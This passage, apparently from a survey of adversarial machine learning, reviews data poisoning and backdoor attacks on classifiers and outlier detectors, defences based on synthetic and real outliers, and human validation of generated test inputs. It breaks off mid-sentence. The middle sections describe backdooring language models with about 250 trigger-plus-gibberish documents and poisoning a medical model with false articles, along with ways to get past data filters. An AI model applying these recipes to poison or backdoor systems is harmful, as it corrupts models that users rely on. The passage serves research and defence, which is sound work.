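Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They altered the training images in the same way but kept the original labels. To a person, an altered image of a dog still looks correctly labelled, but it contains patterns typical of a cat, which a network learns to associate with the label "dog". The network then tends to label ordinary cats "dog". On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was right only about 6% of the time, which is worse than guessing,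 because it had learned false associations.

The method they improved on, *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019), also used a generator. This network produces a small amount of noise for each training image, and learns what noise to add by following a stand-in classifier as it trains. Training on the noisy images, with their labels unchanged, reduced a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 29%. For digits, accuracy fell from 99% to 0.25%, though the noise was much stronger. The same noisy digits also reduced the accuracy of random forests and support vector machines, which aren't neural networks.

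Feng and colleagues suspected that their classifiers had learned the noise instead of the pictures. To check, they showed each classifier only the noise generated for a test image. The classifiers predicted the image's correct label 73% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 95% for digits. The noise was easier to learn from than the picture, so a classifier could fit its training data without learning much else, and it then did poorly on images without the noise.

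These main results come from altering the whole training set, which would be impractical for most attackers. Feng and colleagues instead meant the method as a defence for a dataset owner who agrees to release the data but doesn't want the recipient to build a good model from it. A similar idea lets the operator of a model give poisoned answers to someone who is copying it.

Outlier filters can't help much if every example is poisoned. Changing the training works better. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) recommend adversarial training because it makes faint patterns unreliable clues. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

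### Stronger mislabelling, and backdoors

Zhao and Lao found that relabelling ordinary images was a weak attack on networks with many classes, even for an attacker who can choose the labels. They instead altered an image to raise the score of its true class and lower the score of the class they wanted to favour, then gave it the favoured label. An exaggerated dog labelled "cat" should change what the network classifies as "cat" more than a normal dog with that label would. As with the point (10, 0) labelled "blue", the more confident the classifier is in the true class, the more it has to change to fit the wrong label.

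An attacker can use generated images to plant a backdoor in a classifier. If the attacker just adds a trigger to ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of dogs, the network can learn to recognise the dogs and ignore the trigger. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* compares two ways of making the rest of the picture harder to learn from, so that the network relies on the trigger. One blends the image with another in a generator's latent space, and the other makes an adversarial change to the image. With correct labels, both methods worked much better than the original attack, and the adversarial change was the more effective of the two.

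*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* introduced BATOD in 2024, a backdoor attack on outlier detectors, which decide whether an input belongs to any known class. One kind of trigger makes the detector treat an input from a known class as an outlier, and a second kind does the reverse. Most backdoors instead make a classifier confuse one known class with another. The paper reports that earlier backdoors did little harm to outlier detection because they shift the boundaries between known classes rather than the boundary around all of them.

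This matters for any system that relies on refusing strange inputs. Sehwag and colleagues got out-of-class images past a detector by altering each one separately, whereas a BATOD attacker does the work during training and can then reuse the trigger. As with any backdoor, though, they still have to get the trigger into the input. (Defenders have planted backdoors too, to expose attackers.)

### What filters miss, and how much poison is enough

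A high loss on a new training example is another warning sign. Yang and colleagues proposed recording the loss as each example arrives and checking the model's accuracy after too many high values. In their test on digits, every poisoned example had a higher loss than any normal one, but the poison had labels that differed strongly from the network's predictions. Poison from pGAN with a high α would be harder to separate from normal examples, and genuine examples of a new kind would also raise the loss. The check should work on a poisoned frog if the defender has a clean model with the same features, because that model would classify it as an airplane.

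An attacker who knows the filter can also design around it. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite an earlier attack that gets past outlier filters by adding the filters' limits to the two-level optimisation problem and updating them as the poison changes, though this takes a lot of computation. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* notes that swapping labels does more damage than pGAN only when there is no defence. If that's right, any check on the data forces the attacker to use a weaker attack, even when the filter misses most of the poison.

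How much poison an attacker needs depends mostly on the goal. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* studies attackers who want to steer a model to weights they have chosen. For most classifiers, this is possible only if the share of poison exceeds a threshold, which helps to explain why experiments with different shares have given such different results. Shafahi and colleagues wanted the model to make only one mistake, so they used just 50 images, about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

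For backdoors in large language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionately more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Each document was an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens (words and pieces of words), and the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. A person reading one would notice something wrong, but nobody reads a training set of that size. The result covers a simple and fairly harmless backdoor, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

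Poisoned training text for a language model can also be well written. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write false medical articles and used them to replace as little as 0.001% of another model's training text. The poisoned model produced more harmful medical statements than a clean one but did as well on standard benchmarks. A filter for odd-looking text would not catch these articles, because their only flaw was that they were false. Alber and colleagues instead compared the model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

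## Synthetic outliers that teach a classifier to refuse, from 2017

A strange input in the training data harms a classifier mainly through its label. If a developer labels the same input as belonging to none of the classes, the classifier can learn to refuse similar inputs. An ordinary softmax has no output for this label, because it divides all the probability among the known classes. The developer can either add an extra class for everything else or train the classifier to give the existing classes equal probabilities when none of them fits.

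Either way, the developer needs examples of what the classifier should refuse, which researchers call outliers. Nearly every possible image is an outlier for a digit classifier, so no training set can cover them all. Nguyen and colleagues had tried training on fooling images, which worked for photographs but failed for digits. Much of the research since 2017 has looked for outliers that teach a classifier to refuse other kinds of outliers too.

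### An extra class

Hosseini and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added an extra class called NULL. They wanted to stop attackers who make adversarial examples on a substitute model and submit them to the original. An altered digit still has a correct label, but they argued that refusing it is often safer than guessing. For instance, a doctor can order another test, and a self-driving car can hand control to the driver.

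A classifier that refused every slightly unusual image would be useless, so they made the NULL probability depend on how many pixels the attacker had changed:

1. Train the classifier on clean images.
2. Attack it on a separate set of images, changing one pixel at a time until the label changes. If, say, half of these attacks succeed after changing at most 4% of the pixels, set the NULL probability for images with 4% of their pixels altered to 0.5.
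3. Continue training on a mixture of clean and altered images, with that NULL probability as part of the target.

For a clean MNIST digit, the target assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct digit and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other nine. If an altered image has a NULL probability of 0.5, the correct digit gets 0.45 and the other nine share 0.05.

On MNIST, no adversarial example made on another model produced a wrong digit. On traffic signs, almost none succeeded when the attacker could change only a limited number of pixels, and fewer than 10% did when the attacker could change every pixel by a small amount. The successful attacks made moderate changes, because the classifier usually gave lightly altered signs their original label and labeled heavily altered ones NULL. It also labeled most of the queries an attacker would use to train a substitute NULL, which made it harder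 to copy. But the attacker in these tests always worked on a different model. Someone with the classifier's own weights could search directly for images that avoid NULL.

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, compared three kinds of image for the extra class in a digit classifier:

- Uniform noise, in which every pixel has a random value.
- Mixed digits, each the average of two images of different digits.
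- Shuffled digits, made by cutting an image into square tiles and rearranging them.

The mixed digits resemble the blurry images that Lang and Baum asked people to label in 1992, which people couldn't label consistently. Adding an extra class gives such images the correct label they lacked.

Roos made adversarial examples from the gradients of an ordinary network and tested them on networks with the extra class. Training on noise alone barely helped. Training on mixed digits prevented most errors when the attack changed pixels by up to about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on shuffled digits did so for changes of about 0.5 or more. A network trained on both made almost no errors at any attack strength. Roos's explanation is that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and the attack turns many of them grey, as averaging two digits does.

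Noise had worked well in a smaller experiment with three-pixel images, where random samples soon cover the whole input space. With 784 pixels, random noise almost never looks like a digit, so a network can separate the two without learning a tight boundary around the digits.

The drawback was that the best networks put nearly all images with changes above 0.1 in the extra class, including many that people could easily read. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 99%. Roos tested only MNIST and one simple attack, and cautions that the method may not do as well on photographs or against stronger attacks.

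### A flat probability over the known classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, kept the original classes. They trained the classifier to minimise

average of −log p(correct class) over genuine examples + β · average of KL(U ‖ p) over outliers.

The first part is the ordinary training loss. In the second, U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and β sets how much the outliers count. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(U ‖ p) measures how far the classifier's output p is from uniform:

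KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K).

Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The logarithm of 0.91 is −0.094 and that of 0.01 is −4.605, so the sum in brackets is −41.54. The penalty is −2.303 + 4.154, or about 1.85 nats (the unit of information when the logarithms are natural). If the probabilities are instead 0.19 for one class and 0.09 for each of the others, the penalty is only 0.03 nats, and it is zero when all ten are equal.

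The penalty's gradient with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − 1/K. In the 0.91 example, that is 0.81 for the leading class and −0.09 for each of the others, so training lowers the leading score and raises the others until all are equal. After training, a developer can reject any input whose top probability is below a threshold, because inputs like the training outliers should get low top probabilities.

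Lee and colleagues argued that outliers close to the genuine data are the most useful. They illustrated this with two clusters of points on a plane and 100 outliers. When they scattered the outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier was still overconfident around the clusters. When they used a square 40 units wide, it was confident only at the clusters, even when tested over the larger square. The outliers were about six times as dense in the smaller square. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nobody could generate enough outliers to fill the larger region.

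### Training the generator and the classifier together

To produce outliers close to the data, Lee and colleagues trained a generator G along with the classifier and a discriminator D, the same three kinds of network as in pGAN. The joint objective is

min over G, max over D, min over the classifier, of A + β · B + C.

- A is the average of −log p(correct class) over genuine examples. Only the classifier can change it.
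- B is the average of KL(U ‖ p) over generated images. The classifier lowers it by becoming less confident about them, and the generator lowers it by making images about which the classifier is already unsure.
- C is the same as V in pGAN's objective. The discriminator raises it by telling genuine and generated images apart, and the generator lowers it by making its images look genuine.

C pulls the generated images towards the real data, while B keeps them away from regions where the classifier is confident, so they should end up around the edges of the classes. In practice, training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, and repeats the cycle.

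The table shows how many outliers a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected when its threshold accepted 95% of genuine images. The outliers were photographs of house numbers (SVHN), objects (TinyImageNet) and scenes (LSUN).

| Training | House numbers | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.7% | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| Extra class, trained on house numbers | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flat target, trained on house numbers | 99.8% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
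| Flat target, trained on generated images | 25.4% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

Training with house numbers as the outliers taught the classifier to reject house numbers and little else. The problem was worst when the classifier had an extra class for outliers, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Training with generated outliers was less effective against house numbers but more effective against everything else, and it didn't reduce accuracy on genuine images. More than 60% of the outliers of every kind still got through. A classifier whose own task was to read house numbers did much better, rejecting 98.9% of the scenes, up from 46.3%.

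These figures probably overstate the detector's performance somewhat, because the researchers used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose β and other settings. The outliers were also ordinary photographs, not images altered to evade the detector. Altered images like those of Sehwag and colleagues can get past a classifier of this type, and a backdoor planted in an outlier detector, such as BATOD, can defeat it.

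Lee's generator and classifier are both trained to make B small, so neither is trained to find the classifier's worst mistakes. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's objective, training it to produce images that differ from the genuine data but get a confident label. The classifier then learns to be unsure about them. This is similar to repeatedly evolving fooling images and retraining on them, except that a network generates the images.

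They also reversed the direction of the divergence when training the generator, probably to keep it bounded. KL(U ‖ p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, but KL(p ‖ U) can't exceed log K, or 2.30 nats for ten classes.

When trained on handwritten characters, Lee's generator produced images that looked like complete letters, while the reversed generator produced fragments. Complete letters are poor outliers for a letter classifier, because training on them makes it less confident on genuine inputs. On CIFAR-10, Sricharan and Srivastava report an average improvement in AUROC of about 12% over Lee's method. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random genuine image.

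### Gaps in the boundary and confidence far away

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised two objections to Lee's method. One was that the generator covers only part of the edge of the data. Lee and colleagues had shown generated points all around two clusters on a plane, but their classifier had already trained on outliers from the surrounding area, so it could guide the generator there. Vernekar and colleagues started without that training, and even after a lot of tuning, their generated points gathered along some parts of the edge and left others empty. Nothing in the objective rewards covering the whole edge, and they expected the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

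Their other objection would apply even if the coverage were perfect. Lee and colleagues had hoped that a classifier unsure just outside the data would also be unsure further out. But according to Hein and colleagues' theorem, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input moves outward in almost any direction, unless two or more classes tie for the fastest-growing score. Training on nearby outliers does not enforce such ties. In an experiment with two clusters closely surrounded by outliers, a classifier trained to give every class equal probability on the outliers was highly confident about many distant points. A classifier trained on the same outliers as an extra class rejected those points.

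The two-feature classifier shows why outliers are easier to reject with an extra class. In this example, red scores 2a − b, blue scores 0, and "none" scores 4(|a| + |b|) − 12, which a small ReLU network can compute. The typical red example, (1, 0), still gets an 88% probability of being red, because "none" scores only −8 there. At the distant point (10, 0), red scores 20 but "none" scores 28 and gets over 99.9% of the probability. The extra class also distinguishes two points that red and blue alone could not. Red and blue tie at both (0.5, 1), which is halfway between the clusters, and (10, 20), but "none" scores far below them at the first point and far above them at the second.

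This works if the score for "none" grows faster than the others in every direction. With a flat target, the scores for red and blue would have to grow at exactly the same rate in each direction, which training is unlikely to achieve. Vernekar and colleagues admit they can't prove that "none" will win everywhere, and that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. When they spread the training outliers over the whole test area, both methods worked.

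They suggested that Lee and colleagues found that an extra class worked worse because the generated outliers didn't follow the edge of the data. That can't be quite right, since the outliers in that comparison were real photographs. But photographs of house numbers are unlikely to surround the CIFAR-10 classes either, so it may still be true that an extra class needs outliers on all sides of the data.

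### Making each outlier from a genuine example

Starting each outlier from a different training example makes the outliers at least as varied as the training set. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues did this for open-set recognition, the task of labelling known classes while detecting unknown ones. They call an image counterfactual if it is close to a training example but belongs to none of the known classes.

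The method uses an encoder E, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a generator G, which turns such a list back into an image. As Salehi and colleagues set it out, the search starts from a training image x and looks for the list z that minimises

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

where s₁ to s_K are the classifier's scores for the image G(z). The first term keeps z close to the original in the generator's latent space (the space of these lists). The second is small only if every score is well below zero.

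This second term depends on the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 and scores of −8, −10 and −10 both give the leading class 79% after a softmax, but the term is 2.34 for the first set and 0.0004 for the second. The 1 inside the logarithm acts like an extra class with a fixed score of 0, and the term is the negative logarithm of that class's probability. The search therefore looks for a nearby image that the classifier would assign to "none of these" if it could. The developer then adds the resulting images to the training set as an extra class and trains a new classifier.

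A low score from the old classifier doesn't guarantee that an example lies outside the known classes. If the classifier fails to recognise an unusual but genuine 4, the search may return that 4 as an "unknown", and the new classifier will learn to refuse it. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) addresses a related problem by requiring generated examples to lie in the space of real examples. Its method generates versions of the input for each known class, so it needs no assumptions about what an unknown class looks like.

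In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues proposed their own way of surrounding the data. They assume that genuine images vary in only a few ways, such as the slant or thickness of a digit. A conditional variational autoencoder learns these variations by compressing each image, together with its class, into a few numbers and reconstructing it. For MNIST they used eight numbers. They then made two kinds of outlier:

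- To leave the set of realistic images, they calculated how each pixel changes with the eight numbers, which gives eight directions of realistic variation. They moved the image a random distance in a direction at right angles to all eight. This mostly changed the background.
- To reach the edge of a class while staying realistic, they chose points on the surface of an ellipsoid in latent space that contains 95% of the class's training examples, and turned these points back into images. This mostly changed the digit itself.

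They trained the classifier to put both kinds in an extra class. The table shows the share of outliers that each classifier missed when it accepted 95% of genuine images, so lower is better.

| Known classes | Outliers | Ordinary classifier | Lee's method | Vernekar's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Clothing | Digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
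| Five types of clothing | Five other types | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

The improvement is large in three rows but not in the last. A 7 is a well-formed digit outside the training classes, and training on distorted versions of 0 to 4 didn't help the classifier reject it. The tests also used only small greyscale images. An MNIST image has 776 directions at right angles to the eight realistic ones, and Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that covering them all would take a lot of computation, although a few outliers per image seemed to be enough.

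*Cascade Watchdog*, by Amigo and Bui, uses generated outliers to train a second detector instead of the classifier. The first detector is an autoencoder trained on digits, which rejects any image it reconstructs badly. The generator takes a digit and produces an image at a chosen distance from it, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error on that image is about equal to that distance. Tying each image to a digit stops the generator from making the same few images repeatedly. The second detector is a network that learns to distinguish the digits from the generated images, and it checks everything the autoencoder accepts.

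In a test on pictures of clothing, the autoencoder missed 653. The second network caught 39.8% of these on average, or about 260, without rejecting any genuine digits. The standard deviation between runs was 9.5 percentage points. When allowed to reject 3% of genuine digits, the second network caught about 77%. The pictures that still got through contained angles, ovals and strokes like those in handwriting.

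The generated images worked best at a distance slightly below the autoencoder's threshold. That makes sense, because the second network receives only inputs that the autoencoder has accepted. Much larger distances made the generator fail altogether.

### Real outliers and plain noise

A developer may be able to use real outliers instead of generating them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on large collections of real images or text from other sources, with the same flat target that Lee and colleagues had used. For small photographs, they used a collection of 80 million images from the web, after removing any that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. They tested on kinds of outlier not used in training and, unlike Lee and colleagues, didn't adjust the settings for each kind.

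The measure was the share of genuine images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. Outlier exposure reduced this share from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, and from 66.3% to 14.0% for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier wrongly rejected 32.3% of genuine images. Training with Lee's generator raised this to 37.3%, and further training with real outliers lowered it to 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. AUROC rose slightly with the generator, but most of the improvement came from the real images. Much of the benefit that Lee and colleagues found may therefore have depended on choosing settings separately for each kind of outlier. The comparison doesn't show how well real outliers would have worked alone, because the classifier that trained on them had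 already trained with the generator.

Noise was less useful than either. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to real images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other outliers. Lee and colleagues also found real photographs more useful than noise for training a house-number classifier.

Real outliers used in training don't have to resemble the ones a classifier will receive later. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at rejecting emojis. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their resemblance. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes, its average score on a detection measure was 78.5%. The score rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, but only to 85.3% with 50. Using 50,000 images from the web collection worked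 almost as well as using all of it, so the number of images mattered less.

Outliers closer to the genuine data aren't always better for training. For text, detection improved when the researchers edited the outliers to look more like the known data, because the classifier could no longer rely on superficial differences. But when they gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest to detect, the classifier got better at detecting difficult outliers and slightly worse at detecting noise. A developer who expects both kinds of input probably needs outliers at several distances from the genuine data.

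They also found that an extra class did worse than a flat target, even with these varied outliers. Vernekar's results favour an extra class when the outliers closely surround the data, so the better target seems to depend on which outliers a developer can get.

### Diffusion models as generators

In 2025, several groups turned to diffusion models, which make detailed pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. BOOD takes the features of training images that are closest to the decision boundary, pushes them across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into pictures. GOOD uses an existing classifier to steer the diffusion process towards regions where genuine images are rare. SynOOD repaints parts of genuine photographs (in-painting) and adjusts the results to lie near the border between genuine images and outliers.

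Pictures like these can be far more detailed than the greyscale images in Vernekar's experiments, but a picture near the boundary isn't necessarily an outlier. Features that cross the boundary between "dog" and "cat" might produce an animal that could be either, or simply a cat. Training a classifier to refuse such a picture would make it more likely to refuse pictures of real animals.

A public diffusion model is trained on a huge collection of real pictures. If training on its output improves a classifier, some of the improvement may come from those pictures rather than from the method for placing images near the boundary. Comparing the improved classifier with one trained only on its own dataset can't separate the two effects. A better comparison would be with a classifier trained with outlier exposure, using real photographs from a similarly broad collection.

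## Checking whether generated inputs are valid, from 2018

A picture generated near a classifier's decision boundary may be an outlier, a strange animal or a good picture of a cat. From 2018, several groups systematically asked people to judge such inputs. They mostly measured two properties, validity and label preservation. An input is valid if it could occur in the classifier's intended domain, which for images usually means that a person can confidently give it one of the available labels. An input preserves its label if the label of the example it came from is still correct for it.

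### Asking people for the label

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated images from scratch that they hoped people would label correctly and a classifier wouldn't. Their generator takes a list of random numbers z and a class, such as the digit 3, and returns an image of that class. They searched for the z that minimises

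−log p(wrong label) + λ₁ · drift(z) − λ₂ · log q(3).

Here p is the target classifier's probability, and q comes from a second classifier trained alongside the generator. Drift measures how far z has moved from its random starting point, ignoring small movements. Without it, every search might end at the same image. The last term is meant to keep the image a 3.

The second classifier could be wrong too, so Song and colleagues had people label the images. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, chose one of the ten digits or "N/A" for each image, and the majority's answer became its label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

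Two of the target classifiers had certified defences, which prove for most training images that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause an error. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit for each classifier, and the classifier got all of them wrong. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made for one classifier and 88.8% of those made for the other. They recognised more than 96% of the 8s but only 48% and 57% of the 1s, perhaps because a single stroke can't change much before it stops being a 1. As Song and colleagues say, these results don't break the defences, which cover only small changes to existing images.

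In another test, workers saw a generated image next to a genuine one and tried to pick the generated one. They were right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues also tried ordinary pixel changes large enough to fool the same classifiers about as often, and workers spotted the altered images 93% and 88% of the time. So most of the generated digits had a clear label, but many still looked artificial.

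### What forced choice can show

Song's judges could answer that an image showed no digit. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, removed that option. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, most of which asked people to guess the label a machine had given to a picture. In one experiment, people saw 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, which were evolved CPPN patterns. Each image appeared with the machine's label and a label chosen at random from the other 47.

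People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and disagreed. The table compares the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which Zhou and Firestone emphasised, with the average agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues preferred.

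| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| CPPN pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| CPPN pattern: 48 labels at once | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: find the image that matches a label, out of eight | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: guess the machine's wrong answer | 89% | 16% | 11% |

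With 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the machine on one of the 48 images on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance under this rule. The 88% is good evidence that people weren't just guessing, but it doesn't mean they usually agreed with the machine. The average person matched it on about five images. None of the 335 people who did this task, or a version that simply asked "What is this?", matched it on half. A few easy images raised the average, such as a "chainlink fence" that looks like one. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

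In a forced-choice test, people can pick the best available label without thinking it is correct. Someone who sees a round golden blob and has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" will probably choose "bagel" without believing that it is a picture of a bagel. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the images to 200 people, with four possible labels for each image. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some obvious feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, they paired an orange curve that the classifier labelled a volcano with the alternatives lighter, missile and table lamp.

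How often people agree with the machine depends on the alternative labels they are offered, so neither figure is definitive. Random alternatives make the task too easy, while researchers who choose the alternatives by hand can make it nearly as hard as they like. Zhou and Firestone tried to find a neutral alternative by using the machine's second choice. Dujmović and colleagues object that when a network is more than 99% confident in its first choice, its second choice is weak evidence of which other label a person might pick.

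Agreement between people and the network also depends on which images are used. When Dujmović and colleagues used the fooling image that people had judged least typical of each class, agreement fell below chance. They also made new static images by following a network's gradients, and people couldn't match any of these to its label significantly more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that when a visible pattern fools several accurate networks, people will tend to think it looks like its assigned class. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. People picked the assigned class more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when they were hand-picked, so the resemblance seems loose at best.

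These experiments don't measure validity, because participants couldn't answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of the images. They distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody thinks it is one. Someone reviewing a training set sees one picture with one label and can reject it, so success at forced choice gives little reason to expect fooling images to pass such a review.

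### Inputs that a network treats as real

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from real images and sounds instead. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations as a real one at some stage of a network, though it may otherwise be completely different. In our two-feature classifier, the distant point (10, 18) is a metamer of the typical red example because both have the same score.

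To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a real image's activations at one stage of the network, then used gradient descent to change the pixels of a random noise image until its activations matched. This is network inversion with an inner layer as the target. When these activations match, those in later layers do too, and the network gives the metamer the same label as the real image. They kept a metamer only if it had the same label and its activations matched the real image's far better than two random images' activations match each other.

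About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten image networks, recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks also became much harder to recognise at late stages. Feather and colleagues point out that with only 16 options, people can do better than chance even on badly distorted images. A near-chance score is therefore fairly convincing evidence that people couldn't see the object.

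Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural images. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. However, among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

A validity check that uses only the matched stage or later ones would accept a metamer along with the real image. Checking with a different network might work better. Feather and colleagues found that metamers unrecognisable to people also tended to be unrecognisable to other networks, which suggests that each network ignores some details that others use. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

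### Errors, valid inputs and preserved labels

Software testers generate inputs to find a classifier's mistakes, so they need to know whether an apparent mistake is real. Suppose a tester starts from the red example (1, 0) and counts every generated point that the two-feature classifier labels blue as an error. The tester would report (−10, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0.5), but probably only the last is a real mistake. The point (−10, 0) is invalid because it is far from both clusters. The point (0, 2) is valid, but it is the centre of the blue cluster, so the classifier is right to call it blue. The point (0, 0.5) is closer to the red cluster than to the blue one, so "blue" is probably wrong.

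Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five programs that make such inputs:

- DeepXplore changes an image's brightness or covers parts of it.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad changes the image's latent vector, the short list of numbers from which a generative model produces it.
- Feature Perturbations changes the activations in a generative model's early layers.
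- DeepJanus converts a digit into curves and moves the points that control them.

Each program started from images of the digit 5 and produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a classifier got wrong. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images from pictures of pizzas. Two of 220 people judged each image, and they could say that it belonged to no class. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed, about a quarter of the house numbers.

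They also tested two automated validity checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's own training data, which should reconstruct familiar images better than strange ones. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the training data from a collection of unrelated images. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data and sets the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, here 0.01%.

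The table gives the results for house numbers. The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is only approximate.

| Program | Valid according to DAIV | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Label preserved, among valid images | Valid with label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
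| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 5% |

Sinvad comes second on validity and almost last on preserving labels. Its images look like real house numbers but usually show a different digit from the original. DeepXplore, which is fourth on validity, comes first on preserving labels. On handwritten digits, people judged all of Sinvad's images valid, but only 58% of them were still 5s.

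Label preservation is a slightly strict test because it excludes some real errors. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the classifier reads it as a 7, the classifier is still wrong. Song and colleagues' definition would include such cases, since it counts any disagreement with the oracle as an error.

### How well the automated checkers did

Riccio and Tonella report that the checkers matched human judgement well, with an average accuracy of 78%. But a checker that accepted every image would have been right about 90% of the time, because the two judges agreed on 914 images and called 819 of them valid.

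The 95 invalid images are a better test. DAIV caught 40 of them and SelfOracle 29. These counts overstate how well the checkers detect invalid images, because 30 of the 95 were house numbers generated by DeepJanus. Its digits are black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data, and the checkers rejected nearly all of its images, including the 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV caught ten and SelfOracle none.

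Neither checker caught any of the 18 handwritten digits that people found unreadable, even though DeepXplore had turned some digits almost completely white or black. The two judges agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 "pizzas" and called four of those ten invalid, but both checkers accepted all ten.

Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on varied photographs learns the small details found in almost any picture, so it can also reconstruct meaningless combinations of them. People judge an image by whether it shows anything, but the checkers test whether it resembles the training data. Neither checker tests whether the image's label is still correct.

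### Comparing newer image generators

The five programs differ in both how they make images and how they search, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search with three kinds of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. For each image, the search minimises

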